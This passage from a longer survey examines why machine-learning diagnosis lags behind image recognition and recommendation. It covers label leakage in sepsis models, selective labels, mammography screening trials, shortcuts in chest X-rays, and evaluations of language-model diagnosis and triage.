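In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a model that used only whether doctors had ordered a test had an AUC of 0.85. Under the stricter evaluation, it would give every patient the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5. A model that detected falling blood pressure before anyone reacted would keep its accuracy.

To apply the rule, a tester would:

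1. List the actions that show suspicion of the disease, before looking at any results.
2. Find the earliest such action for each patient.
3. Discard every prediction made from that moment on.
4. Cut off the patients without the disease at comparable times.
5. Report how many cases have no predictions left, because the model gave no warning at all for them.

The fourth step is easy to forget. Epic's first model produced 72 scores a day. A patient without sepsis who stays for six days has more than 430 scores, while a patient whose doctor orders a culture after five hours has about 15 before the order. The highest of 430 scores will often exceed the highest of 15 by chance. If a tester cuts off the scores only for patients with sepsis, the model will look worse than it is, which may partly explain how an AUC could fall below 0.5.

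*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports how much a model's measured performance depends on the evaluation method. Researchers applied one model to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Its AUC was 0.67 when they graded every hourly prediction made before sepsis began, and 0.61 when they graded a single prediction made at a fixed time before it. When they graded each stay by its highest score, the AUC rose if they cut off the comparison patients' records at matched times.

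The rule uses orders as a stand-in for suspicion, but a doctor may be worried for an hour before ordering anything, and some lactate tests are routine. A model can also detect suspicion from entries made before the first order, such as more frequent readings by a nurse. The rule cannot help with patients whose illness nobody recognised, because the record does not list them as cases.

### Models trained to imitate clinicians

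Some developers deliberately use clinicians' judgement as the label. Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, trained a model on 707,598 primary care visits by people aged 65 and over at Penn Medicine, an academic health system in Pennsylvania. The model predicts which of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders the clinicians would have entered, rather than the correct diagnosis.

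Developers had practical reasons for training models to predict what most clinicians would do. In primary care, many decisions never lead to a definitive diagnosis, so developers often have no correct answer to use as a label. There is also evidence that a group of clinicians tends to do better than its individual members. Such a model could remind a doctor of a common disease they have overlooked, and most diagnostic errors involve common diseases.

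A visit note usually names the diagnosis, so to limit leakage the developers gave the model only the symptoms from the current visit's note. Its average AUC was 0.896 across the diagnoses, and almost exactly 1.0 for common ones such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

High blood pressure is usually permanent, and doctors record it at visit after visit, which makes a score of 1.0 easier to achieve. When Streiffer and colleagues removed patients' past diagnoses from the inputs, the average AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.651. No other type of input mattered nearly as much. The model is therefore good at predicting that a known disease will be recorded again, which is a different skill from recognising a new one.

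Ten primary care clinicians then reviewed 799 of the visits without knowing whether each list of diagnoses and orders came from a model or from the original clinician. They counted the items they disagreed with and those they thought were missing. For diagnoses, they typically counted one per visit for both models and clinicians, and the average difference between the two was within the limit of one that the researchers had set in advance. The models' lists of orders were clearly worse than the clinicians'. The reviewers worked from charts, so they could not judge whether a list had missed something that only a person in the room would have noticed.

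Streiffer and colleagues also asked primary care staff to name colleagues who were skilled at diagnosis, and refined a second version of the model on the visits of the 25 who stood out. This version had a lower average AUC for diagnoses (0.823) than the first.

An imitation model can also learn clinicians' mistakes. If doctors tend to miss dementia or depression in some groups of patients, a model that copies them will miss it too, and will look accurate because it matches their judgement. Streiffer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and compare it to the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in a program trained on costs. Streiffer's team found no marked differences between groups in how often the reviewers disagreed with the model, but they point out that this does not show that the original care was fair.

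### Passing on the nurses' concern

A model that repeats a suspicion can be valuable if it tells someone who does not yet share it. Nurses may struggle to justify a worry to a doctor before the patient's vital signs change. They leave comments in the record, but other staff rarely read them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. A worried nurse could once circle a number in red on a paper chart, but electronic records offer no equally visible signal.

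CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), is a warning system built around this problem. It uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments as signs of concern. Every hour, it converts these into a risk score that the whole care team can see, according to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

Researchers tested CONCERN in a trial that randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one death fewer for every 250 patients. The trial included 33,024 hospital encounters with the system and 27,869 without it, according to Patient Safety Solutions. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN and stays were 11.2% shorter.

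This is stronger evidence than any AUC, because the trial measured what happened to patients. However, it does not show how much of the benefit came from the predictions, because hospitals also got a new display and staff training, and either could have led staff to watch at-risk patients more closely.

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, looked at the predictions alone. They used data from 63,285 intensive care patients in American hospitals, 5.4% of whom died or had a cardiac arrest, and made one prediction per patient, 12 hours before that event or discharge.

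| Information used | AUC | Share of alerts that were right | Share of cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score from vital signs and alertness | 0.67 | 12% | 24% |
| How often staff recorded observations | 0.67 | 19% | 23% |
| Both | 0.71 | 26% | 28% |

The number of readings was as informative as a standard score based on their values, and combining the two was better than using either alone. Patients who later deteriorated averaged 37.5 heart rate readings, against 24.7 for the others. Part of that difference may reflect hospital rules that require more frequent checks on very ill patients, and the data do not distinguish those checks from ones prompted by a nurse's own concern.

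*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports a similar result for messages between clinicians. The messages contained signs of deterioration that standard warning scores missed, and combining the messages with the scores worked better than using either alone.

CONCERN would do badly if testers discarded every prediction made after a nurse had begun to check a patient more often, because those checks are its main source of information. Testers therefore have to judge a warning's timing by when the people who receive it act. For a system meant to alert doctors, the fair test is whether it does so before they act.

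The number of readings, like flags for missing values, would lose its meaning if recording habits changed, for example if a hospital switched to automatic monitoring or nurses recorded extra readings to raise a patient's score.

### Early data on children with sepsis

Another way to predict illness before doctors suspect it is to use only the data that staff routinely collect soon after a patient arrives. A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in December 2025 did this for more than 2.3 million visits by children to emergency departments. Belfer, who summarised it for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, reports that the models used data from the first four hours of care to predict which children would develop sepsis within 48 hours, before any organ had begun to fail. The AUC was 0.92 for a simple model and 0.94 for a more complex one.

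The inputs included vital signs, age and signs of a complex medical history, which do not depend on a doctor's suspicion. They also included a nurse's triage rating of how urgently the child needed care, and part of the models' accuracy may come from that judgement. Four hours is also long enough for a doctor to examine a child and order a blood culture, so the AUC alone does not show how many of these children doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

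Even with this accuracy, most alerts would be false, because sepsis is rare in children. With the alert threshold set to catch 90% of cases, an alert from the complex model multiplied the odds of sepsis by at least 4.7. If 1 in 200 children had sepsis, about 2.3% of flagged children would have it.

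## Diagnosis compared with image recognition and recommendation

A sepsis model learns from records that clinicians filled in, and its developers test it against diagnoses that clinicians made. Both facts create difficulties that a program for recognising cats in photographs does not face. A program that recommends films shares some of these difficulties, yet film services use such programs routinely. Comparing the three tasks on the same properties helps separate the features of medical data that hold back machine learning in diagnosis from those that do little harm.

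| | Recognising objects in photographs | Recommending films or products | Diagnosing from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the input contain the answer? | Yes, almost always | Partly: past choices reveal a person's taste, but not tonight's mood | Often not |
| Who supplies the label, and from what? | Anyone who looks at the same photograph | The user, by choosing, watching or rating | Clinicians and coders, from the patient, the tests and later events |
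| How soon do errors show? | At once | Within minutes or days | Within hours or years, or never |
| What does an error cost? | Usually very little | A dull evening or a returned parcel | Sometimes a life |
| Can the system run experiments? | It rarely needs to | Yes, on large numbers of users every day | Only in trials with ethical approval |
| How stable is the setting? | Very stable | Tastes and catalogues change fast, but new data arrive daily | Diseases change slowly, but tests, treatments and codes change often |

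The harm an error does depends on the use as well as the task. A driverless car also recognises objects in images, and its mistakes can kill someone. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, suggest that errors in most other uses do little harm, and about as much as each other, which may be why developers outside medicine have paid little attention to the odd mistakes that programs make. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. Most of those errors are presumably clinicians' own, so the figure is also an argument for better tools.

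### Why a photograph contains its own answer

To build a training set for recognising cats, developers pay people to look at photographs and type "cat" or "no cat". The people do not need to know who took the picture or what happened next. If $X$ is the photograph and $g$ is the judgement of the person looking at it, the label is

$$Y = g(X)$$

so the input suffices by construction. The label may be wrong about the world, for example if the cat is a very good toy. But the developers grade the program on whether it agrees with people who looked at the same picture, and everything those people used is in the file.

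A diagnosis depends on facts outside the patient's record. A man with chest pain may have a blocked artery, but in the first hour his record might contain only a pulse, a heart tracing and two typed sentences. The labels used to train a model can also be unreliable, as some diagnosis codes are. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) calls medical imaging a natural opportunity for machine learning because radiologists are trained to make a diagnosis from a fixed input, the image.

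The missing facts set a ceiling on accuracy. Take all the cases with the same input, and let $p$ be the share for which the answer is yes. The best possible yes-or-no answer is wrong for a share of

$$\min(p,\; 1-p)$$

A program that diagnoses patients from their records can have a much higher minimum error rate than one that labels photographs. If 30 of 100 patients with identical records have pneumonia, the most accurate possible program gives all 100 the same diagnosis, no pneumonia, and is wrong about 30 of them. When 98 of 100 people say that a photograph shows a cat, a program that labels it a cat disagrees with only 2 of them.

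### Ratings that people choose to give

A film rating is a sound label because only the viewer can know whether they enjoyed the film. But people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so the ratings they never give would be lower on average than those they give. These ratings are therefore missing not at random, like the lactate tests that doctors skip when a patient looks well.

Suppose 1,000 people use a film service. Half of them would give a certain horror film five stars and the other half would give it one.

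| | Would give 5 stars | Would give 1 star |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that such a person watches and rates it | 80% | 10% |
| Ratings on file | 400 | 50 |
| People each rating stands for | 1.25 | 10 |

The average rating on file is 4.56, but the true average is 3.

The bottom row of the table contains the remedy. If people who hate the film have a 10% chance of rating it, each one-star rating stands for ten such people and should count ten times. Let $Y_i$ be person $i$'s rating, $R_i = 1$ if it is on file, $P_i$ the chance that it would be, and $N$ the number of people. The corrected average is

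$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,R_i = 1}\frac{Y_i}{P_i} = \frac{400 \times 5 \times 1.25 + 50 \times 1 \times 10}{1000} = 3$$

Inverse probability weighting is a statistical method that corrects for missing data by giving more weight to records that were less likely to be observed. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommendation, and compared showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug.

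The service has to know the chances. If it decides by itself what to show, as with advertisements, it can compute them. If people choose for themselves, it can show the film to a small random sample. Suppose half of that sample give it one star. One-star ratings make up 11.1% of the ratings on file, and 45% of all users rated the film, so the chance that someone who hates it rates it is

$$\frac{0.111 \times 0.45}{0.5} = 10\%$$

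Schnabel and colleagues first showed that uncorrected ratings can lead a developer to choose the worse of two sets of predictions. They simulated a film service in which they knew every true rating and revealed about 5% of them, mostly high ones. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other gave five stars to some four-star films. The first set was worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. Measured on the revealed ratings alone, however, its error was 0.011 and the other set's was 0.173. Weighting the revealed ratings recovered the true errors almost exactly.

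They then used real ratings from two sources. In a collection of song ratings from Yahoo, 15,400 people had rated songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. A model trained on the self-chosen ratings had an average squared error on the random songs of 0.99 with weighting and 1.89 without it. The gain was much smaller when 290 people rated coats in a mock online shop (1.09 with weighting and 1.20 without).

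Even in recommendation, the method fails if some people have no chance of rating an item, because no rating exists to represent them. If the chance is tiny, a single rating may count for hundreds of people, which makes the result erratic. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) points out that the method also needs either ratings from a randomised trial or outside information about the users and items. According to *StableDR* (2022), later methods combined weighting with estimates of the missing errors, or drew on a small set of random ratings.

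A film service can easily collect ratings of randomly chosen films. A hospital could do something similar with a harmless test, such as measuring lactate in a random sample of patients who give no cause for concern, but it could not pass an instrument into the arteries of randomly chosen people. Without a random sample, developers have to estimate from the record how likely each patient was to be tested, and the record omits some of the doctors' reasons for testing.

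### Breast screening

If incomplete input holds diagnosis back, machine learning should do well where the input is nearly complete. Reading screening mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, is a good test. The software gets the same image as the radiologist, who usually has not met the woman. Screening programmes also invite every woman in an age range, so having a mammogram does not mean a doctor was worried about her.

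Giving a program more information appears to help little. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) discusses a study of 30,724 Norwegian screening examinations in which a commercial program had an AUC of 0.93. Also giving it the women's earlier images made no significant difference.

The label for a mammogram comes from a tissue sample or from what happens to the woman later, whereas a person can label a photograph of a cat by looking at it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancer was found between two rounds of screening. Radiologists found no sign of cancer on 82 of the mammograms (69%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46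 such cancers, the share with no visible sign was 41%, and an AI program marked the right spot in 35% of the cases and a wrong one in 24%. Some of these tumours may not have existed on the day of the mammogram.

The largest trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), took place in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In AI-supported screening, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

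| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. The rate of missed cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial shows that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better. Radiologists using AI also had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

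The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds with AI (82 against 93). Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Most of the 76 extra cancers found with AI were therefore probably ones that a later round would have caught or that would never have caused trouble. Early detection is useful in the first case but exposes women to unnecessary treatment in the second, and two years of follow-up is too short to show how many cancers were of each kind.

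Results from one trial may not transfer everywhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of studies published between 2015 and 2025, puts the average AUC of programs working alone at about 0.89. The plausible range for a new screening programme is 0.73 to 0.96, so its managers would have to test the software on their own patients. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that result from GEMINI, an evaluation in the United Kingdom. In November 2026 England began a three-year trial with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

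*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where a program flags growths in the live video of the bowel. Topol counts 40 randomised trials of the colonoscopy software, in which doctors using it found over 20% more growths. In both breast screening and colonoscopy, the program works from the same pictures as the doctor, and a doctor checks its suggestions.

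### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays have been much more troublesome, although radiologists also read them from the image. Two early studies found that these X-rays contain many shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease and don't predict it reliably in other data.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained programs to find pneumonia on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the second figure is imprecise.)

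The reason was probably a large difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Rating every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. The programs could use this difference, because a program trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time.

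Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by building new training sets of 20,000 patients. When both hospitals in the training set had the same rate of pneumonia, the program did about as well on patients in Indiana as on new patients from those hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, the program did better on new patients from the two hospitals, but not on patients in Indiana.

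Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a shortcut closer to the disease, which was the treatment for it. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube placed between the lung and the chest wall. In a widely used public collection of NIH X-rays, 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. A program trained on the collection had an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

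Patients without a chest drain are the ones who still need the diagnosis. Suppose that, among 100 patients with a collapsed lung, a program flags 76 of the 80 who have a drain and 10 of the 20 who do not. It finds 86% of all cases but only half of the untreated ones, which can be fatal. The drain is there because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so the program has the same fault as a sepsis model that reacts to an order for antibiotics.

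### Whether the shortcuts persist

Those programs are several generations old, and newer ones often learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of the newer programs on the same NIH collection. Five detected collapsed lungs better when the patient had a drain than when they did not, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure suited to rare conditions. The sixth detected collapsed lungs no better than guessing in another collection.

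Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, examined one of the six, MedCLIP, after training a simple classifier on top of it. The AUC was 0.840 on X-rays with a drain and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. But everyone in the drain group had a drain, including the people without a collapsed lung, so the drain could not help to pick out the collapsed lungs within that group. The small gap may therefore hide some reliance on drains. The drain labels for people without a collapsed lung, which a program had produced, were also unreliable. Three of the five "no drain" images that the researchers inspected showed a drain. Another public collection contained an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

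General-purpose models may have the same weakness. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one such model, when asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, relied partly on wires such as pacemaker leads. The paper describes these wires as clues that a doctor already suspected something was wrong.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) reports a different failure. It tested five freely available models, four of them adapted for medicine, on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two models detected none of the 432 X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung. Each wrong answer from these two came with a fluent explanation, which typically named the sign of a collapsed lung and denied that it was there. Two others detected 38% and 67%. The model that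 detected 38% had the best average accuracy over all seven conditions, so anyone choosing by the average would have chosen a model that missed most collapsed lungs.

The result was the same on a second collection in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung by hand, so poor labels do not explain it. The two failing models again found none of the 432 collapsed lungs, not even the largest. The models' internal values did contain the information, because a simple classifier attached to them could pick out collapsed lungs that the models had reported as absent. A program can therefore fail to give an answer that its input contains. These were fairly small models. In one family, a larger version found 57% instead of 38%, but in another, a version ten times larger found only 4%.

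### Which differences hold diagnosis back

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in breast screening, according to Lund University, even though errors there are serious and feedback is slow. A missed tumour can kill, and it may take two years to show. The MASAI trial took nearly five years from its first participant to its final results, while a film service can test a change within days. Serious errors and slow feedback therefore cannot fully explain why machine learning is adopted less in diagnosis. High stakes raise the amount of evidence that hospitals need before they adopt a program, but do not prevent researchers from collecting it.

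Missing data alone do not explain the difference either. Schnabel and colleagues ran a simulation using 100,000 ratings of 1,683 films by 944 people, so about 94% of the possible ratings were missing. Few hospital datasets have such a large share missing. Models can also learn shortcuts from ordinary photographs, so shortcuts are not specific to medicine. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention a program that might call any dog in the snow a wolf.

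Two differences matter more. The first is whether the input contains the facts that decide the answer, as a mammogram usually does and the record of a tired patient at a first visit often does not. The second is whether anyone can learn the right answer for people whom nobody suspected of being ill. A person can look at a photograph again, a film service can show films at random, and a screening programme can examine everyone it invites and follow them for two years. Everyday diagnosis has no similar way to correct for selective labels, which exist only for the patients someone chose to test.

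Chest X-rays illustrate the second difference. The image contains about as much information as the radiologist uses, but it also reflects earlier decisions about the patient's care. A doctor ordered it for a reason, sicker patients tend to go to particular hospitals and machines, and treated patients may have tubes in their chests. A model can use these patterns as shortcuts instead of recognising the disease itself. Such earlier decisions are much less of a factor in screening.

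Imaging is an imperfect test of how much data matters, however, because it differs from the rest of diagnosis in other ways too. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram has one narrow question to answer, and radiologists are in short supply. Each reads hundreds of these images a week, most without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a 2025 report from Germany. Screening programmes therefore had a strong practical reason to adopt AI that a general practitioner with a puzzling patient may not have.

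## Whether the missing information can be captured

Developers are trying to capture information missing from patient records by giving models clinicians' notes, letting programs question patients, recording visits, and training on far larger collections of records.

### Reading clinicians' notes

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Earlier prediction models mostly needed numbers and codes, but a language model can use a free-text note as written. A note might include details that the code for chest pain omits, such as that the pain began while the patient was shovelling snow and that his wife had never seen him so pale.

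A note still contains only what somebody typed. In the earlier example of 100 pneumonia patients with identical records, nurses worried about 20 patients, 8 of whom deteriorated, while 2 of the other 80 did. Suppose the nurses typed their worry into the notes half of the time. The notes would then record worry about 10 patients, of whom 4 deteriorated, and no worry about the other 90, of whom 6 did. A model that used the notes would have an AUC of 0.67 among these patients, halfway between guessing (0.5) and the 0.83 it could reach if the nurses always recorded their worry.

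In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested o1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, on real notes from 79 patients. They chose the patients at random from those a Boston emergency department had admitted over two weeks. They gave the model and two experienced doctors, who had never met the patients, the text on file at three points in each patient's care. The model and each doctor listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors, who could not tell which lists came from the model, compared the lists with a final diagnosis based on the whole record.

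| Text available | o1 listed the right or a very close diagnosis | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Science* published a final version, covering 76 patients, in April 2026. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the model was right or nearly right at triage for 67.1% of patients, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

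The two doctors, like the model, could not see the patients, so the comparison answers Meehl's question of who makes better use of the same information. It doesn't show that the model would beat a doctor who had examined the patient. The later notes also contained the treating doctors' reasoning, so a program that used them could partly repeat what those doctors already suspected. The model's lead over the better of the two doctors fell from nine patients at triage to three on admission.

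### Published cases and ordinary patients

The gap between models and doctors is much larger on published cases. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, has one language model play five roles, including one that looks for flaws in the favoured diagnosis and one that tracks the cost of tests. It correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 36% for doctors who could look things up, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report. The doctors were generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist.

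One of the cases was a patient who kept falling, had weak legs and bruised easily. An ordinary language model ordered tests for nerve disease and missed the answer. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and diagnosed scurvy. A program can make that connection only if the file mentions how little fruit the patient ate. Doctors who write up cases for publication already know the diagnosis, so they know which details matter. A busy emergency doctor may never ask about fruit. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* points out that the *Science* paper on o1 warns that existing tests may overstate how well AI does with messy data.

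*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain, without selecting the interesting ones. A program starts with the triage record and the patient's history on arrival, orders examinations and tests one at a time, each with a price, and decides when it has enough information to name a diagnosis. The paper tested ten language models on 400 of the visits. The best was right about half of the time, and the models missed between 24.5% and 45.3% of the most urgent conditions, such as heart attacks and clots in the lung. The model with the best average score missed 30.2% of these conditions, a larger share than two lower-scoring models did.

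Doctors tried to diagnose the patients from the same 400 visits, and some of the newer models were more accurate than the doctors. Diagnosing chest pain from a file is evidently hard for doctors as well as models. Wu and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the leading commercial models may do better.

Building this benchmark raised two difficulties that a better model would not remove. Doctors write the history in a discharge summary at the end of the stay, and it often states the diagnosis, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each history as it would have stood on arrival. And when a program ordered a test that the real doctors had not ordered, the file contained no result, which is the problem of selective labels again. The final diagnosis is also an unreliable standard for grading. The most common one, at 7.4%, was "chest pain", which is a symptom. Other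 benchmarks grade programs against discharge codes, which include conditions that nobody could have known about on admission, as *EarlyDx* (2026) points out.

MIRA, a German system, had to get its information from patients played by another AI program. In more than 500 emergency cases, it was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six doctors, according to 赵 in *《自然》刊登研究*, a Chinese report on two papers in *Nature*. The cases covered only eight conditions, and MIRA's developers accept that real patients give less orderly accounts, with more gaps and contradictions.

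### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Trials that measure what happens to patients are rare. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review that found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, of which 1,048 used real patients' data and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

One of the largest took place in clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi, where most clinicians have three years of training and no senior colleague to consult. Software called AI Consult sends what the clinician has typed to a language model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, so the software can prompt the clinician to record them while the patient is still in the room.

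In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the software. Independent doctors who checked notes from these visits found 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then randomised 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients. Experts also rated the recorded diagnoses in this trial as more appropriate with the software, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher.

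According to one of the researchers (Michigan Public, 2026), failures are so uncommon in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a benefit. The software may also have improved the notes more than the care. Experts judged the diagnoses from notes that the software had prompted clinicians to complete, and a fuller note makes the same diagnosis look better founded. Clinicians also fully followed the advice after only 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed.

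### Programs that question the patient

A program that works from a note cannot recover information that the writer forgot to ask for. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system, interviews patients by text chat. It keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing facts, and uses these to choose the next question. It starts near what Blois calls Point A, where almost any cause is possible.

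Google first tested AMIE on actors playing patients. In one such study, which 赵 also describes, its treatment plans followed British guidelines more closely than the plans of 21 general practitioners did. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with 100 real patients, who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. A doctor watched every chat and could stop it, but never had to. Clinic staff received the transcript before the appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's answers worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the chart.

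AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and the final diagnosis was first on the list for 55. Doctors who did not know which diagnoses came from AMIE rated them about as highly as the clinic's, although they found the clinic's plans more practical and better value for money. AMIE worked without the patient's record, a physical examination or the sound of the patient's voice, while the clinic's staff had all three and often AMIE's transcript as well.

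The final diagnosis was an uncertain standard of correctness. For 52 of the 98 patients, it was a clinician's opinion that no test had confirmed, and that clinician may have read AMIE's list first. The patients were also not typical, because staff had already ruled out emergencies and patients were eligible only if they had a single complaint and a laptop or desktop computer. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 100 patients completed a chat.

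AMIE's questions exposed errors in the records. Two patients had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their chart. One wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem. But when AMIE was on the wrong track early in a chat, asking more questions did not improve its accuracy, while its confidence still rose as it did in successful chats.

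### Chatbots that advise people on their own

Far more people consult general chatbots, without a doctor's supervision. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health soon after OpenAI launched it in January 2026. Mount Sinai's researchers tested it in a *Nature Medicine* study, which appears to be the one Terracciano cited in defence of clinical intuition. They wrote 60 scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance, for a total of 960 conversations. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was.

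ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than the doctors did. It also overrated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. In one asthma scenario, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

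OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found from the released data that the 52% came from only four scenarios, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis. Each scenario had 16 variations, and the chatbot's answer was not urgent enough in 33 of the 64. Asthma accounted for 28 of those 33. The instructions also required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions.

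Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the basic version of the same four scenarios to six other leading models in different formats.

| Format | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer in free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 21% |

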